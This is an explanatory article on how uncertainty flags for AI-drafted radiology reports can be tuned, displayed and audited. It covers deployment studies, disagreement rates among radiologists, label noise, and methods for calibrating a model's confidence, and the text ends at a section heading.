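# Uncertainty flags on AI-drafted clinical reports: how to tune, show and audit them so that clinicians keep responding

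## AI-drafted reports and what an uncertainty flag does

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) describes an image for the clinician treating the patient. AI systems can now draft the report from the image, and the radiologist then checks, edits and signs it. An uncertainty flag is a visible mark on the draft, or on one sentence in it, meaning that the text is more likely than usual to be wrong. Flags are meant to direct a busy reader's attention to where it is most needed. Whether they do depends partly on how well the software can predict its own errors, and partly on how radiologists respond to flags after seeing a few hundred of them.

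### From image to signature

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital academic system based in Chicago, built a system that drafts reports on plain X-rays and put it into daily use in November 2023. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, June 2025) describes how it worked. In an invented example, a 70-year-old man comes to the emergency department with a cough and a fever. A technician takes a chest X-ray, and the image enters the hospital's electronic record. Ordinarily it would go straight to the reporting software, where a radiologist looks at it, reads the clinical history and dictates a report, usually from scratch or from a blank template.

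At Northwestern, a server also received the image, along with one earlier X-ray for comparison, the stated reason for the examination, and the names of the procedure and the radiologist. The model produced a draft in a median of three seconds. When the radiologist opened the right template in the dictation software, the draft was already in its fields. The radiologist compared the text with the image, made any necessary changes and signed the report. Other clinicians act on the signed version.

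The median draft needed about 31 word changes (substitutions, additions or deletions) per 100 words drafted for chest X-rays, and about 63 for other body parts. Many of these edits were presumably stylistic, so a changed word is weak evidence of an error.

Huang and colleagues compare the arrangement to a senior radiologist correcting a trainee's report. The comparison is good, except that a trainee can point to the line that gave trouble. An uncertainty flag is an attempt to get the same information from software. It could appear beside the patient's name on the worklist before anyone opens the study, as a banner over the whole draft, as shading on a single sentence, or as a prompt at signing. The Northwestern paper describes none of these on its drafts. Any such flag needs a confidence score, a number meant to track the chance that the text is correct.

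### Three ways for a draft to be wrong

Suppose the 70-year-old's X-ray shows pneumonia at the base of the right lung and a small nodule near the top of the left. The draft mentions the pneumonia, adds a small pool of fluid on the left side, and describes the heart as normal in size.

The draft reports fluid where there is none, which is an invented finding, or what the AI literature calls a hallucination. It also omits the nodule, which is a missed finding. If it had put the pneumonia in the left lung, or called a large patch small, that would have been a wrong description of a real finding. The Northwestern reviewers sorted errors in finished reports into similar categories of extraneous content, omission and context.

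An error is clinically significant if it could change how the patient is treated. A mistake in describing an old, healed rib fracture usually would not change treatment.

A sentence-level flag can only mark text that is in the draft. It could mark the sentence about the invented fluid, or one that put pneumonia on the wrong side, but no amount of tuning will make it point to the nodule, which the draft omits. Explicit negatives, which are common in reports, are a partial exception. If the draft includes the words "no nodule", software can flag that statement as doubtful. If the draft doesn't mention nodules at all, only the whole draft can be flagged, and the radiologist has to search the image without knowing what to look for.

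This limit affects many cases. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a statement from the drafting company, reports results from its internal validation on 14 types of actionable finding. On average, the company's draft included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed. That is a real benefit if the figure holds up, but the other 37% were missing from the draft too. A sentence flag could not have helped with those unless the draft expressly denied them.

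### What a flag is not

Northwestern's system did produce another kind of warning. Software searched the AI drafts for signs of an unexpected pneumothorax that needed prompt treatment. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and kill. Between February and April 2024, the software screened 97,651 X-rays and picked out 78, just over one a day. (The researchers did not show clinicians these alerts.) Such an alert means that somebody should look at the patient's image soon, whereas an uncertainty flag means that somebody should check a sentence in the draft. A textbook pneumothorax that the model identifies with high confidence needs an alert but no flag, while a doubtful sentence about an old fracture needs only a flag.

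Ordinary hedging is different again. A radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" is reporting a limit of the image. A hazy patch on an X-ray can be infection, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung, and even the best radiologist might not be able to tell which. A sentence can therefore be correct with a hedge or wrong without one.

In the Northwestern data, the screening software missed nine pneumothoraxes that met its criteria. The radiologist's report had described eight of them as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", but the AI drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The drafts' wording gave no warning in the cases where radiologists had doubts, so a useful flag would have to be based on something else.

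### How far drafting had come by December 2026

Drafts save time, though estimates of how much vary widely. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using an AI drafting model with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had it. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error on that 29-second saving was 21.5 seconds either way, so the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Colleagues without access to the model showed no change over the same period, so it is unlikely that reporting had simply become faster for everyone.

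Companies report bigger gains. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Hall (2026) interviewed Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners. Kottler put the improvement at 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports. Harrison.ai cites a pilot reader study in which a draft cut reporting time by 49%. The Northwestern figure is the smallest of these and the best documented, and it comes from a model that was small for its time.

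The Northwestern study found no sign that faster reporting made the signed reports worse. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half from before the model was introduced and half written with it, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Later corrections were similarly rare, at 16 reports before the model and 17 after. But the study did not assign cases at random, and 400 reports per group could easily be too few to reveal a small change in the rate of rare, serious errors.

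On 30 November 2026, the medical AI company Aidoc released the results of a much larger evaluation, of its drafting system First Read. According to Aidoc's account in *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), independent subspecialist radiologists rated reports from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which readers had used the tool. They recorded discrepancies, meaning differences between two readings of the same images, and judged which were likely to be clinically important.

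On CT, the rate of such discrepancies was 2.4% with First Read and 4.4% without it. On chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. That is about one fewer discrepancy per 50 CT reports and one fewer per 67 chest X-ray reports. This is the most encouraging result so far for the quality of reports written from drafts. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and the comparison depends heavily on how cases were divided between the two groups, since an easier mix of cases in the First Read group could produce the same gap.

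Both evaluations looked at reports after a radiologist had finished with them. A good signed report can come from a good draft or from a bad draft that a careful radiologist corrected. The second possibility matters more for flags, and assessing it requires data on the raw drafts.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) quotes hallucination rates from a study with readers at several hospitals, which Hong published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026. Harrison.ai's own model, Harrison.Rad 1, had the lowest rate at 5.7%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 had a rate of 10.8%, and two research systems, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, had rates of 19.3% and 53.8%. Mall and colleagues work for Harrison.ai, so they had an interest in choosing a comparison that favoured its model. The highest rate is more than nine times the lowest, so a flag tuned on one drafting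 model cannot simply be moved to another. These are also older models, and Harrison.ai released Harrison.Rad 2 for research use in November 2026.

A hallucination rate counts invented findings but not missed ones. Mall and colleagues report a broader measure, clinical acceptability, from a 2025 challenge that the American College of Radiology and the hospital group Mass General Brigham ran on 117 cases. Participants rated Harrison.Rad 1's drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations and radiologists' reports in 79.6%. Even reports written by radiologists were therefore rejected in about one in five evaluations.

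Regulators have so far encouraged the leading products but have not authorised them for use. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, granted First Read a "breakthrough device designation", which is meant to speed a promising device to market but does not permit its sale. Aidoc (2026) describes First Read as investigational, neither cleared nor approved, and says the designation covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the company is designing the tool to draft text on more than 100 findings.

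Harrison.ai received the same designation for its drafting software in late November, also without clearance. Its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have won marketing authorisation. Some drafting tools are already on sale, including HOPPR's Presto. It assembles a draft from the outputs of whichever AI models a practice has chosen, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

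There is also no settled way yet to grade drafts in bulk. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month FDA contract, starting in June 2026, to develop one. Several language models will grade human and AI reports on about a million examinations and pass the worst disagreements to radiologists. The project is meant to catch rare failures that conventional reader studies, which cover a few hundred cases, miss. The contractor, Cognita, belongs to Mosaic, which has an interest in how drafts score.

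### Counting a flag's successes and failures

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain a clinically significant error, and a flag marks 160 of the 1,000. These counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Significant error in draft | No significant error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

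The flag's sensitivity is the share of erroneous drafts that it marks, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Its specificity is the share of correct drafts that it leaves unmarked, 810 of 900, or 90%. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked drafts that contain an error, 70 of 160, or 44%. The flag rate is the share of all drafts that it marks, 160 of 1,000, or 16%.

Radiologists notice an alert's PPV, the share of its alerts that are correct, more than the sensitivity and specificity that developers often quote. Northwestern's pneumothorax alert had a specificity of 99.9%, but of the 78 X-rays it flagged, 56 showed a pneumothorax and only 30 led to a call to the clinical team. When a finding is rare, even a tiny error rate among the many normal cases produces a large share of the alerts.

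To override a flag is to dismiss it without changing the report. This is often the right response, and in the table it would be right 90 times out of 160. Alarm fatigue is a lasting decline in people's response to alarms, including correct ones, after many unhelpful ones. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output, or on its lack of a warning, despite evidence that one would otherwise have acted on. Aidoc itself lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

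These last two terms name the two ways a flag can fail. A radiologist who checks the 160 flagged drafts finds nothing seriously wrong in more than half of them. After some weeks, the radiologist may start dismissing flags without reading them, including the 70 that mark real errors as well as the 90 false warnings. Alternatively, the radiologist may keep responding to every flag but come to treat the other 840 drafts as safe and read them faster, even though 30 of them, about one in 28, contain an error that could change a patient's treatment. A stricter threshold, with fewer flags, eases the first problem but tends to worsen the second, because some drafts with errors lose their flags and are then read less closely.

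## How often radiologists disagree, and what then counts as an error

The counts in that table depend on knowing which 100 of the 1,000 drafts contain a significant error. In practice, another radiologist decides this by reading the same images and comparing their reading with the draft. Published rates of disagreement between radiologists run from under 1% to more than 30%. When it is unclear who is right, the sensitivity and PPV that researchers report for a flag are uncertain too.

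### Four estimates of the discrepancy rate

Pfeifer and Dinh (2021), in *Discrepancy rates of preliminary and final reports for after-hours pediatric teleradiology interpretations*, studied a children's hospital that had no radiologist on site between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Paediatric radiologists working remotely sent preliminary reports on urgent scans overnight. In the morning a local radiologist wrote the final report with the preliminary one in view, and recorded whether the two differed and whether the difference would change the patient's treatment (an "actionable" discrepancy). The study includes 8,778 of these comparisons, made over 30 months. As a benchmark, Pfeifer and Dinh use an earlier meta-analysis of 58 studies of adult CT.

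*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies in which a second radiologist read images that a first had already read. It leaves out studies that dealt only with screening or with trainees' reports. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Madden Yee, 2018) describes an analysis in which Andrew Rosenkrantz of NYU Langone Medical Center and colleagues pooled 29 studies of second interpretations. These often happen when a patient moves to a specialist hospital and a radiologist there reads the old scans again.

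| | Examinations | Any discrepancy | Clinically important discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of adult CT, 58 studies | 388,123 | 7.7% | 2.4% (major) |
| Second interpretations, 29 studies (Madden Yee) | 12,676 | 32.2% | 18.6% (changed management) |
| Double reading, 46 studies (Geijer and Geijer) | not pooled | not pooled | 0.4% to 22% |
| Overnight paediatric scans (Pfeifer and Dinh) | 8,778 | 14.4% | 1.6% (actionable) |

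Geijer and Geijer did not pool the studies they reviewed because definitions of an important discrepancy varied too much. Even within a single set of scans, the rate depends heavily on the definition. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants checked 993 overnight CT and MRI reports by trainees. They disagreed with something in 14.5% of the reports, found a discrepancy that altered management in 5.6%, and called the discrepancy major in 1.8%. Any of these figures could be reported elsewhere as "the discrepancy rate". In a series of 512 trauma CTs that Geijer and Geijer include, the second reader differed from the first in 30% of cases, but the patient's care changed in only 2.3%.

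The disagreement rate also depends on how cases are chosen. In two Norwegian studies in the same review, the first reader decided which scans a colleague should read again, and presumably picked the hard ones. Second readers made clinically important changes to 14% of the abdominal CT reports and 9% of the chest CT reports. An American team discussed 11,222 randomly chosen examinations in groups and thought that 2.7% of the reports should change. The rate also varies by body part. The meta-analysis of adult CT found major discrepancies in 0.8% of head scans and 2.8% of chest scans.

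The disagreement rate also depends on the second reader's expertise. At the low end of Geijer and Geijer's range, neuroradiologists reviewed 1,081 emergency head CTs and found four clinically significant errors. At the high end, paediatric radiologists at a children's hospital reviewed 773 cases referred from elsewhere. In studies like the second one, the specialist is usually both the second reader and the standard of truth, so every difference is counted as the first reader's error. Geijer and Geijer warn that this may inflate the rate. Rosenkrantz and colleagues found that the second reading was the accurate one in 90.5% of the cases where the two differed. Counting every difference as the first reader's mistake would therefore be wrong about one time in ten.

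I would not, however, put the whole gap down to specialist training.

 

Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* (2021) describes a study of remote readings for community hospitals. In that study, discrepancies were no more common when radiologists read outside their subspecialty, except on advanced examinations.

Blinding perhaps has the largest effect on the measured disagreement rate. In the meta-analysis of adult CT, the major discrepancy rate was 2.0% in the 43 studies where the second reader could see the first report, and 12.1% in the five where the second reader could not. Five studies are few, and the plausible range for the second figure is about 4% to 29%. Still, a radiologist who edits an AI draft is also unblinded, so their corrections probably understate how often a fresh reading of the same images would have differed from the draft.

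Individual radiologists vary a great deal even when the hospital, the procedure and the pool of scans are the same. In Pfeifer and Dinh's study, the local radiologists disputed between 4.8% and 32.8% of the overnight reports they checked. Two of them disputed almost exactly the same share, about a third, but one called 0.8% of reports actionably wrong and the other 5.5%.

### Grading a disagreement

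Many radiology departments grade discrepancies with RADPEER, a scoring system from the American College of Radiology. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the current scale, in which 1 means agreement with the original report, 2 an understandable miss and 3 an unacceptable miss. The letter "b" marks a clinically significant miss, so 3b is the worst grade.

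*Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) reports a direct test of an earlier, four-grade version of the scale. The researchers took 25 cases from their department's quality assurance database, removed the names, and gave 21 subspecialist radiologists the images and a description of each discrepancy. The radiologists' agreement had a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

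Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists each review the same 100 drafts and each reject ten. They reject the same five drafts and accept the same 85, so they agree on 90. Two people who each rejected ten drafts at random would agree on 82 on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, gives one scheme in which anything below 0.40 is poor, but notes that such bands are controversial.

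By that standard 0.11 is very low. Grouping the ratings by whether a case would go to further review raised it only to 0.20. Kappa has a known weakness here, because it depends on how ratings are split between categories as well as on how often raters agree. If the two radiologists in the example had each rejected 50 drafts and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. All 25 cases in the study were already on file as discrepancies, and such a narrow range of cases tends to lower kappa. But in 20 of the 25 cases the raters also disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all, which is hard to explain by this weakness in kappa.

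AI-written reports are not obviously easier to grade. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists sorted a model's chest X-ray reports by risk and chose the same category 55% of the time. Kappa was 0.303, which implies about 35% agreement by chance alone. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.446.

Radiologists seem to do better at finding errors than at agreeing on which ones matter. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in reports, each intended to be clinically significant, and gave the reports to four radiologists who did not know where the errors were. On 16 reports with nothing planted, the radiologists logged three errors in 32 readings. On the others, the number they logged rose steadily with the number planted. But they graded 71% of the invented findings (hallucinations) as insignificant. A developer who labels every hallucination a serious error will therefore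 train a flag to interrupt radiologists over errors they consider minor.

### Panels that judged human and AI reports side by side

Another approach is to skip the second reading and ask a panel whether a report is good enough, without saying who wrote it. The Healthcare AI Challenge, whose acceptability figures appeared earlier, did this with 113 participants and 2,840 evaluations, according to Mall and colleagues. Participants saw the image and the report, and gave their verdict before learning whether a human or an AI had written it, according to a company statement on Business Wire. This was a conference contest, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) offered a trophy to the state chapter with the highest weighted participation, which rewards quantity more than care.

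Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues ran a more controlled version. Seven thoracic radiologists independently judged reports from a commercial Soombit.ai model, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. The X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public outpatient dataset (ReachMD, *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting*, 2026). The comparison with human reports left out intensive care.

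Lim and colleagues, at the same hospital, had three thoracic radiologists judge reports on 478 emergency patients. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, with nine radiologists and three reviews of each study.

| Panel and criterion | Radiologists' reports accepted | AI drafts accepted |
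|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI Challenge, clinically acceptable | 79.6% | 65.4% |
| Hwang's panel, at most minor revision | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Hwang's panel, no revision | 75.7% | 66.8% |
| Lim and colleagues, at most minor revision (AIRead model) | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| Lim and colleagues, no revision (AIRead model) | 43.5% | 58.2% |
| Sharma and colleagues, no changes needed | 84.6% | 79.3% |

The column for human reports shows that radiologists accepted between 44% and 85% of their colleagues' reports without changes, depending on the panel. A flag that perfectly predicted which reports Lim's panel would not accept as written would go off on more than half of the reports written by radiologists.

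Lim's result is also the only one in which AI drafts beat radiologists, and it should be read with caution. Both senior authors were affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The human reports had a median length of five words, in line with the concise Korean style, and some were written during a national strike that had increased the remaining radiologists' workload. The study included only patients who had a chest CT on the same day. Hwang's set included people having routine check-ups, so it is not surprising that its human reports fared better.

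Reports that are accepted equally often can also contain different mistakes. Under Hwang's looser criterion, AI and radiologist reports had nearly the same acceptance rate, yet the AI reports identified 81.2% of X-rays with an abnormality needing referral, against 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. The AI reports also described normal X-rays as abnormal much more often, with a specificity of 81.0% against 93.6%. A hospital worried about missed disease and one worried about unnecessary scans could reasonably want different flags for the same drafts.

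### What an imperfect judge does to a flag's score

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study at Northwell Health, a New York health system, that measured how often a single radiologist's report is the wrong standard. Aidoc's software checked 32,501 CT scans of the lung arteries for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and agreed with the radiologist in 97.8% of cases. Thoracic radiologists then reviewed the roughly 700 disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

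When the software reported a clot and the radiologist did not, the reviewers agreed with the radiologist 85.6% of the time and with the software 14.4% of the time. An evaluation that treated the radiologist's report as the truth would have counted those 14.4% as false alarms too. The review did not cover scans on which the software and the radiologist agreed, where both might have made the same mistake. The reviewers also had to answer only a yes-or-no question about one disease, which is easier than judging a whole report.

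Statisticians call mistakes in the standard of truth label noise. To see how it affects a flag, suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a significant error. A good flag marks 100 drafts, of which 80 contain one, so its true PPV is 80%. The judge, a competent radiologist, recognises 75% of the drafts with errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | Drafts with an error | Correct drafts | Drafts the judge rejects |
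|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 60 + 1 = 61 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 15 + 44 = 59 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 120 |

The judge agrees with 61 of the 100 flags, so the measured PPV is 61%. Measured sensitivity falls further below its true value, to 51% (61 of the 120 drafts the judge rejected) instead of 80%. Most of that drop comes from the 44 correct, unflagged drafts that the judge rejected.

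Improving the flag would not fix this, because the measured PPV cannot exceed the judge's sensitivity. A perfect flag, marking all 100 drafts with errors and no others, would have a measured PPV of 75%, because the judge would recognise only 75 of them. This judge is not unusually bad. Two such judges working independently would agree with a kappa of about 0.42, which is higher than the unweighted kappa for the two radiologists in *TransXplainRRG*, although those two used a finer scale.

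It helps to have more judges decide what counts as an error. If three of them voted and the majority decided, the same flag would have a measured PPV of 68% and a sensitivity of 74%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic, since a faint nodule is hard for any of them to see. The section on audits covers how to settle such disagreements.

Label noise affects flags on single sentences more than flags on whole reports, because a smaller share of sentences contain errors. Sharma and colleagues' reviewers wanted changes to 20.7% of AI reports but 2.6% of AI sentences, or 26 in every 1,000. If they wrongly objected to one correct sentence in 100, about ten of those 26 objections would be mistaken.

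The ceiling holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the flag. A judge who can see the flag may look harder for something to object to, which makes the measured PPV too high. The PPV can also exceed the ceiling if the flag has been fitted to the judge's habits, a real risk when developers train confidence scores against one reference report per image.

Some of those habits are matters of style. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), the language model GPT-4o listed discrepancies between trainees' breast imaging reports and the versions their supervisors had finalised. Human readers dismissed some of them. One wrote "this is stylistic", and another thought the difference between two neighbouring categories of suspicion did not matter in that case. A flag trained on such discrepancies would partly predict a particular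 supervisor's preferred phrasing.

How often a radiologist's reports are marked as faulty may depend heavily on who wrote them. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), an automated checker marked 14.1% of 638 radiology reports as possibly inconsistent or wrong, but the share ranged from 4.8% for one radiologist to 27.5% for another. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in care or caseload. But most of the marks concerned mismatches within or between the findings and the impression (the summary at the end), which writing habits could easily affect.

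### "Probably wrong" and "experts would split"

Some sentences have no settled answer for a flag to predict. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, five readers, three of them trainees, each chose follow-up plans for 60 cases of hazy lung nodules, which may or may not become cancer. Pairs of readers chose different plans for the same case 39% of the time.

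If a draft recommends one of the plans and a flag marks the sentence as probably wrong, the radiologist may look again, find the recommendation defensible and dismiss the flag. This usually counts as a false alarm, and it makes the next flag a little easier to ignore. A flag marking the point as one on which experts often differ would have been correct, and would have called for a different response, perhaps more cautious wording or a colleague's opinion. Looking at the image again is the right response to an invented pool of fluid, but it will not settle a question on which specialists disagree.

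With one label per report, developers cannot distinguish a sentence that every radiologist would reject from one that half would reject. A single reader will always reject the first and will reject the second half the time, in which case the two labels are identical. A confidence score of 50% is also ambiguous. It may mean that experts would split evenly, or that they would all agree but the software cannot predict which way. Several independent readings of at least a sample of drafts would show which it is. Without them, developers should not present a flag as evidence of either.

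## How a model estimates its own uncertainty about a report

Software has to compute a flag's confidence score before a radiologist checks the draft. Researchers have five main ways to get the score from the drafting model itself, and some use a second model to compare the draft with the image. On chest X-ray reports, the published scores are better than chance, but usually by a modest margin.

### Five ways to get a score

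A drafting model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest confidence score for a sentence is the average probability of its tokens, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated those probabilities. But in the sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung), "small" could as easily have been "trace". The probability is split between the two words, which lowers the average even if the finding is not in doubt. A stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" can get a high average simply because it is common.

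In another method, called P(True), the software asks the model whether the report it has drafted is true, then reads off the probability of the answer "true" against "false". Wording affects this estimate less, but the same model both writes and checks the report.

The software can also have the model write the report several times, with some randomness, and measure how much the versions agree. If eight versions out of ten mention the effusion, that finding scores 80%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two well-known forms of this method. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between the versions, while semantic entropy first groups them by meaning, so that "small effusion" and "trace of fluid" count as the same answer. Both require the hospital to pay for ten drafts of each report. They also catch only errors that vary between versions, because a mistake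 that appears in all ten scores 100%.

A fourth source is the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing each token. Developers collect drafts of known quality and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict quality from those numbers. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that buys a closed product usually lacks.

Finally, developers can prompt any model to state its confidence as a number or in words. Words make a rough scale, though. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) used language models to rank 42 hedging phrases from radiology reports by how much certainty they convey. Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases and, on average, agreed with the ranking on 78% of them. Hedges also describe the limits of an image rather than the chance that the draft is wrong.

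### Calibration and separation

Researchers grade confidence scores in two ways, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from observed accuracy. To compute it, sort the items into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

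ECE = Σ (items in group / all items) × |accuracy − confidence|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, of which 80 are correct, and two invented scores, A and B, grade them.

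| Score | Confidence given | Sentences | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 60% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| B | 40% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Score A has an ECE of 0, because exactly 80% of the sentences scored at 80% are correct. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every sentence has the same score, so a flag couldn't use it to separate likely errors from the rest. Score B is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.32. But of the 1,600 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong sentence, B ranks the correct one higher in 1,216 and ties in 368, for an AUROC of 0.875. A flag on B's 20 low-scoring sentences would catch 16 of the 20 errors and raise four false alarms.

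B is also easy to fix. If the software prints 95% instead of 60% and 20% instead of 40%, the ECE falls to 0 and the ranking stays the same. Relabelling A's scores in this way would not improve its ranking. AUROC therefore matters more for deciding which sentences to mark, and ECE matters mainly if the radiologist will see the percentage.

This happens with real models too. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on multiple-choice questions about medical images. On one benchmark, a prompting method called SteerConf had an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. Their own method, which retrains the model, had a worse ECE of 0.184 but a much better AUROC of 0.926. They explain that methods like SteerConf produce scores that cluster near the benchmark's average accuracy, as score A does. But the retrained model had been trained on questions from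 that benchmark, and its AUROC on a second one was only 0.640.

### ConRad and its rivals

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) compared all five methods on radiology reports and added their own method, ConRad, which trains a model to state better confidence scores. They used MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model from Google with about four billion parameters, compressed to save memory. The model wrote poor drafts of the findings section for chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of images and radiologists' reports, and gave each draft a confidence score from 0 to 10.

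To grade those numbers, the researchers measured the quality of each draft with GREEN. In GREEN, a language model compares the draft with the radiologist's original report, weighs matched findings against clinically significant errors, and gives a score from 0 to 1. Because this score is continuous rather than a right-or-wrong label, they measured separation on whole reports by correlation instead of AUROC.

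| Source of the score | ECE | Correlation with GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| P(True) | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| Stated number, prompting only | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Stated number, ordinary training | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Stated number, ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worst. Stated confidence has also done poorly in other tests. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models with questions about 856 chest X-rays. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.411 for GPT-5.1. Qwen2-VL, an older open model, claimed 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained a hallucination.

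The prompt matters a great deal, though. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026), the larger MedGemma-27B classified images of bowel tissue and gave 96% of them the same confidence. The AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. Restructuring the prompt made both the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its answers to five versions of the prompt useful for picking out errors.

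Rankings of the methods do not transfer well between tasks, so developers have to compare the methods on their own drafts. On text-only tasks, *MultiHaluDet* (2026) found that token probabilities and P(True) were no better than chance, while its own probe reached an AUROC above 0.98 on one dataset. *HalluScan* (2026) found that self-rating did slightly better than agreement among samples (0.688 versus 0.638).

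### Why ConRad's reward favours truthful numbers

ConRad uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same images, each with a confidence number, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward follows the logarithmic scoring rule:

reward = s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

Here p is the stated confidence and s is the quality of the text. For a whole report, s is its GREEN score. For a single sentence, s is 1 if the original report supports the sentence and 0 if it does not.

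Suppose that sentences of a certain kind turn out to be supported 70% of the time. The average reward then depends on the stated confidence like this:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.76 |
| 99% | −1.39 |

The best policy is to state 70%. For any true rate q, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals q, the only point where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero. A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and many natural-looking rules lack it. For example, if the reward were p for a supported sentence and 1 − p for an unsupported one, stating 70% would earn 0.58 on average and stating 100% would earn 0.70, so training would teach the model to overstate its confidence. Senoglu and colleagues used a different proper rule, the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence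 and outcome.

The training changed only the confidence tokens, so that the model would not alter its reports to make them easier to grade. Average GREEN was 0.283 when the model wrote only a report, 0.257 when the prompt also asked for a confidence number, and 0.252 after ConRad training. Most of that small loss came from asking for the number. The probe avoids this loss because it reads the hidden states and doesn't change the prompt. Its margins of error for ECE and correlation also overlap with ConRad's. A company that controls its own drafting model might reasonably prefer the probe.

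### What ConRad's results mean for a flag

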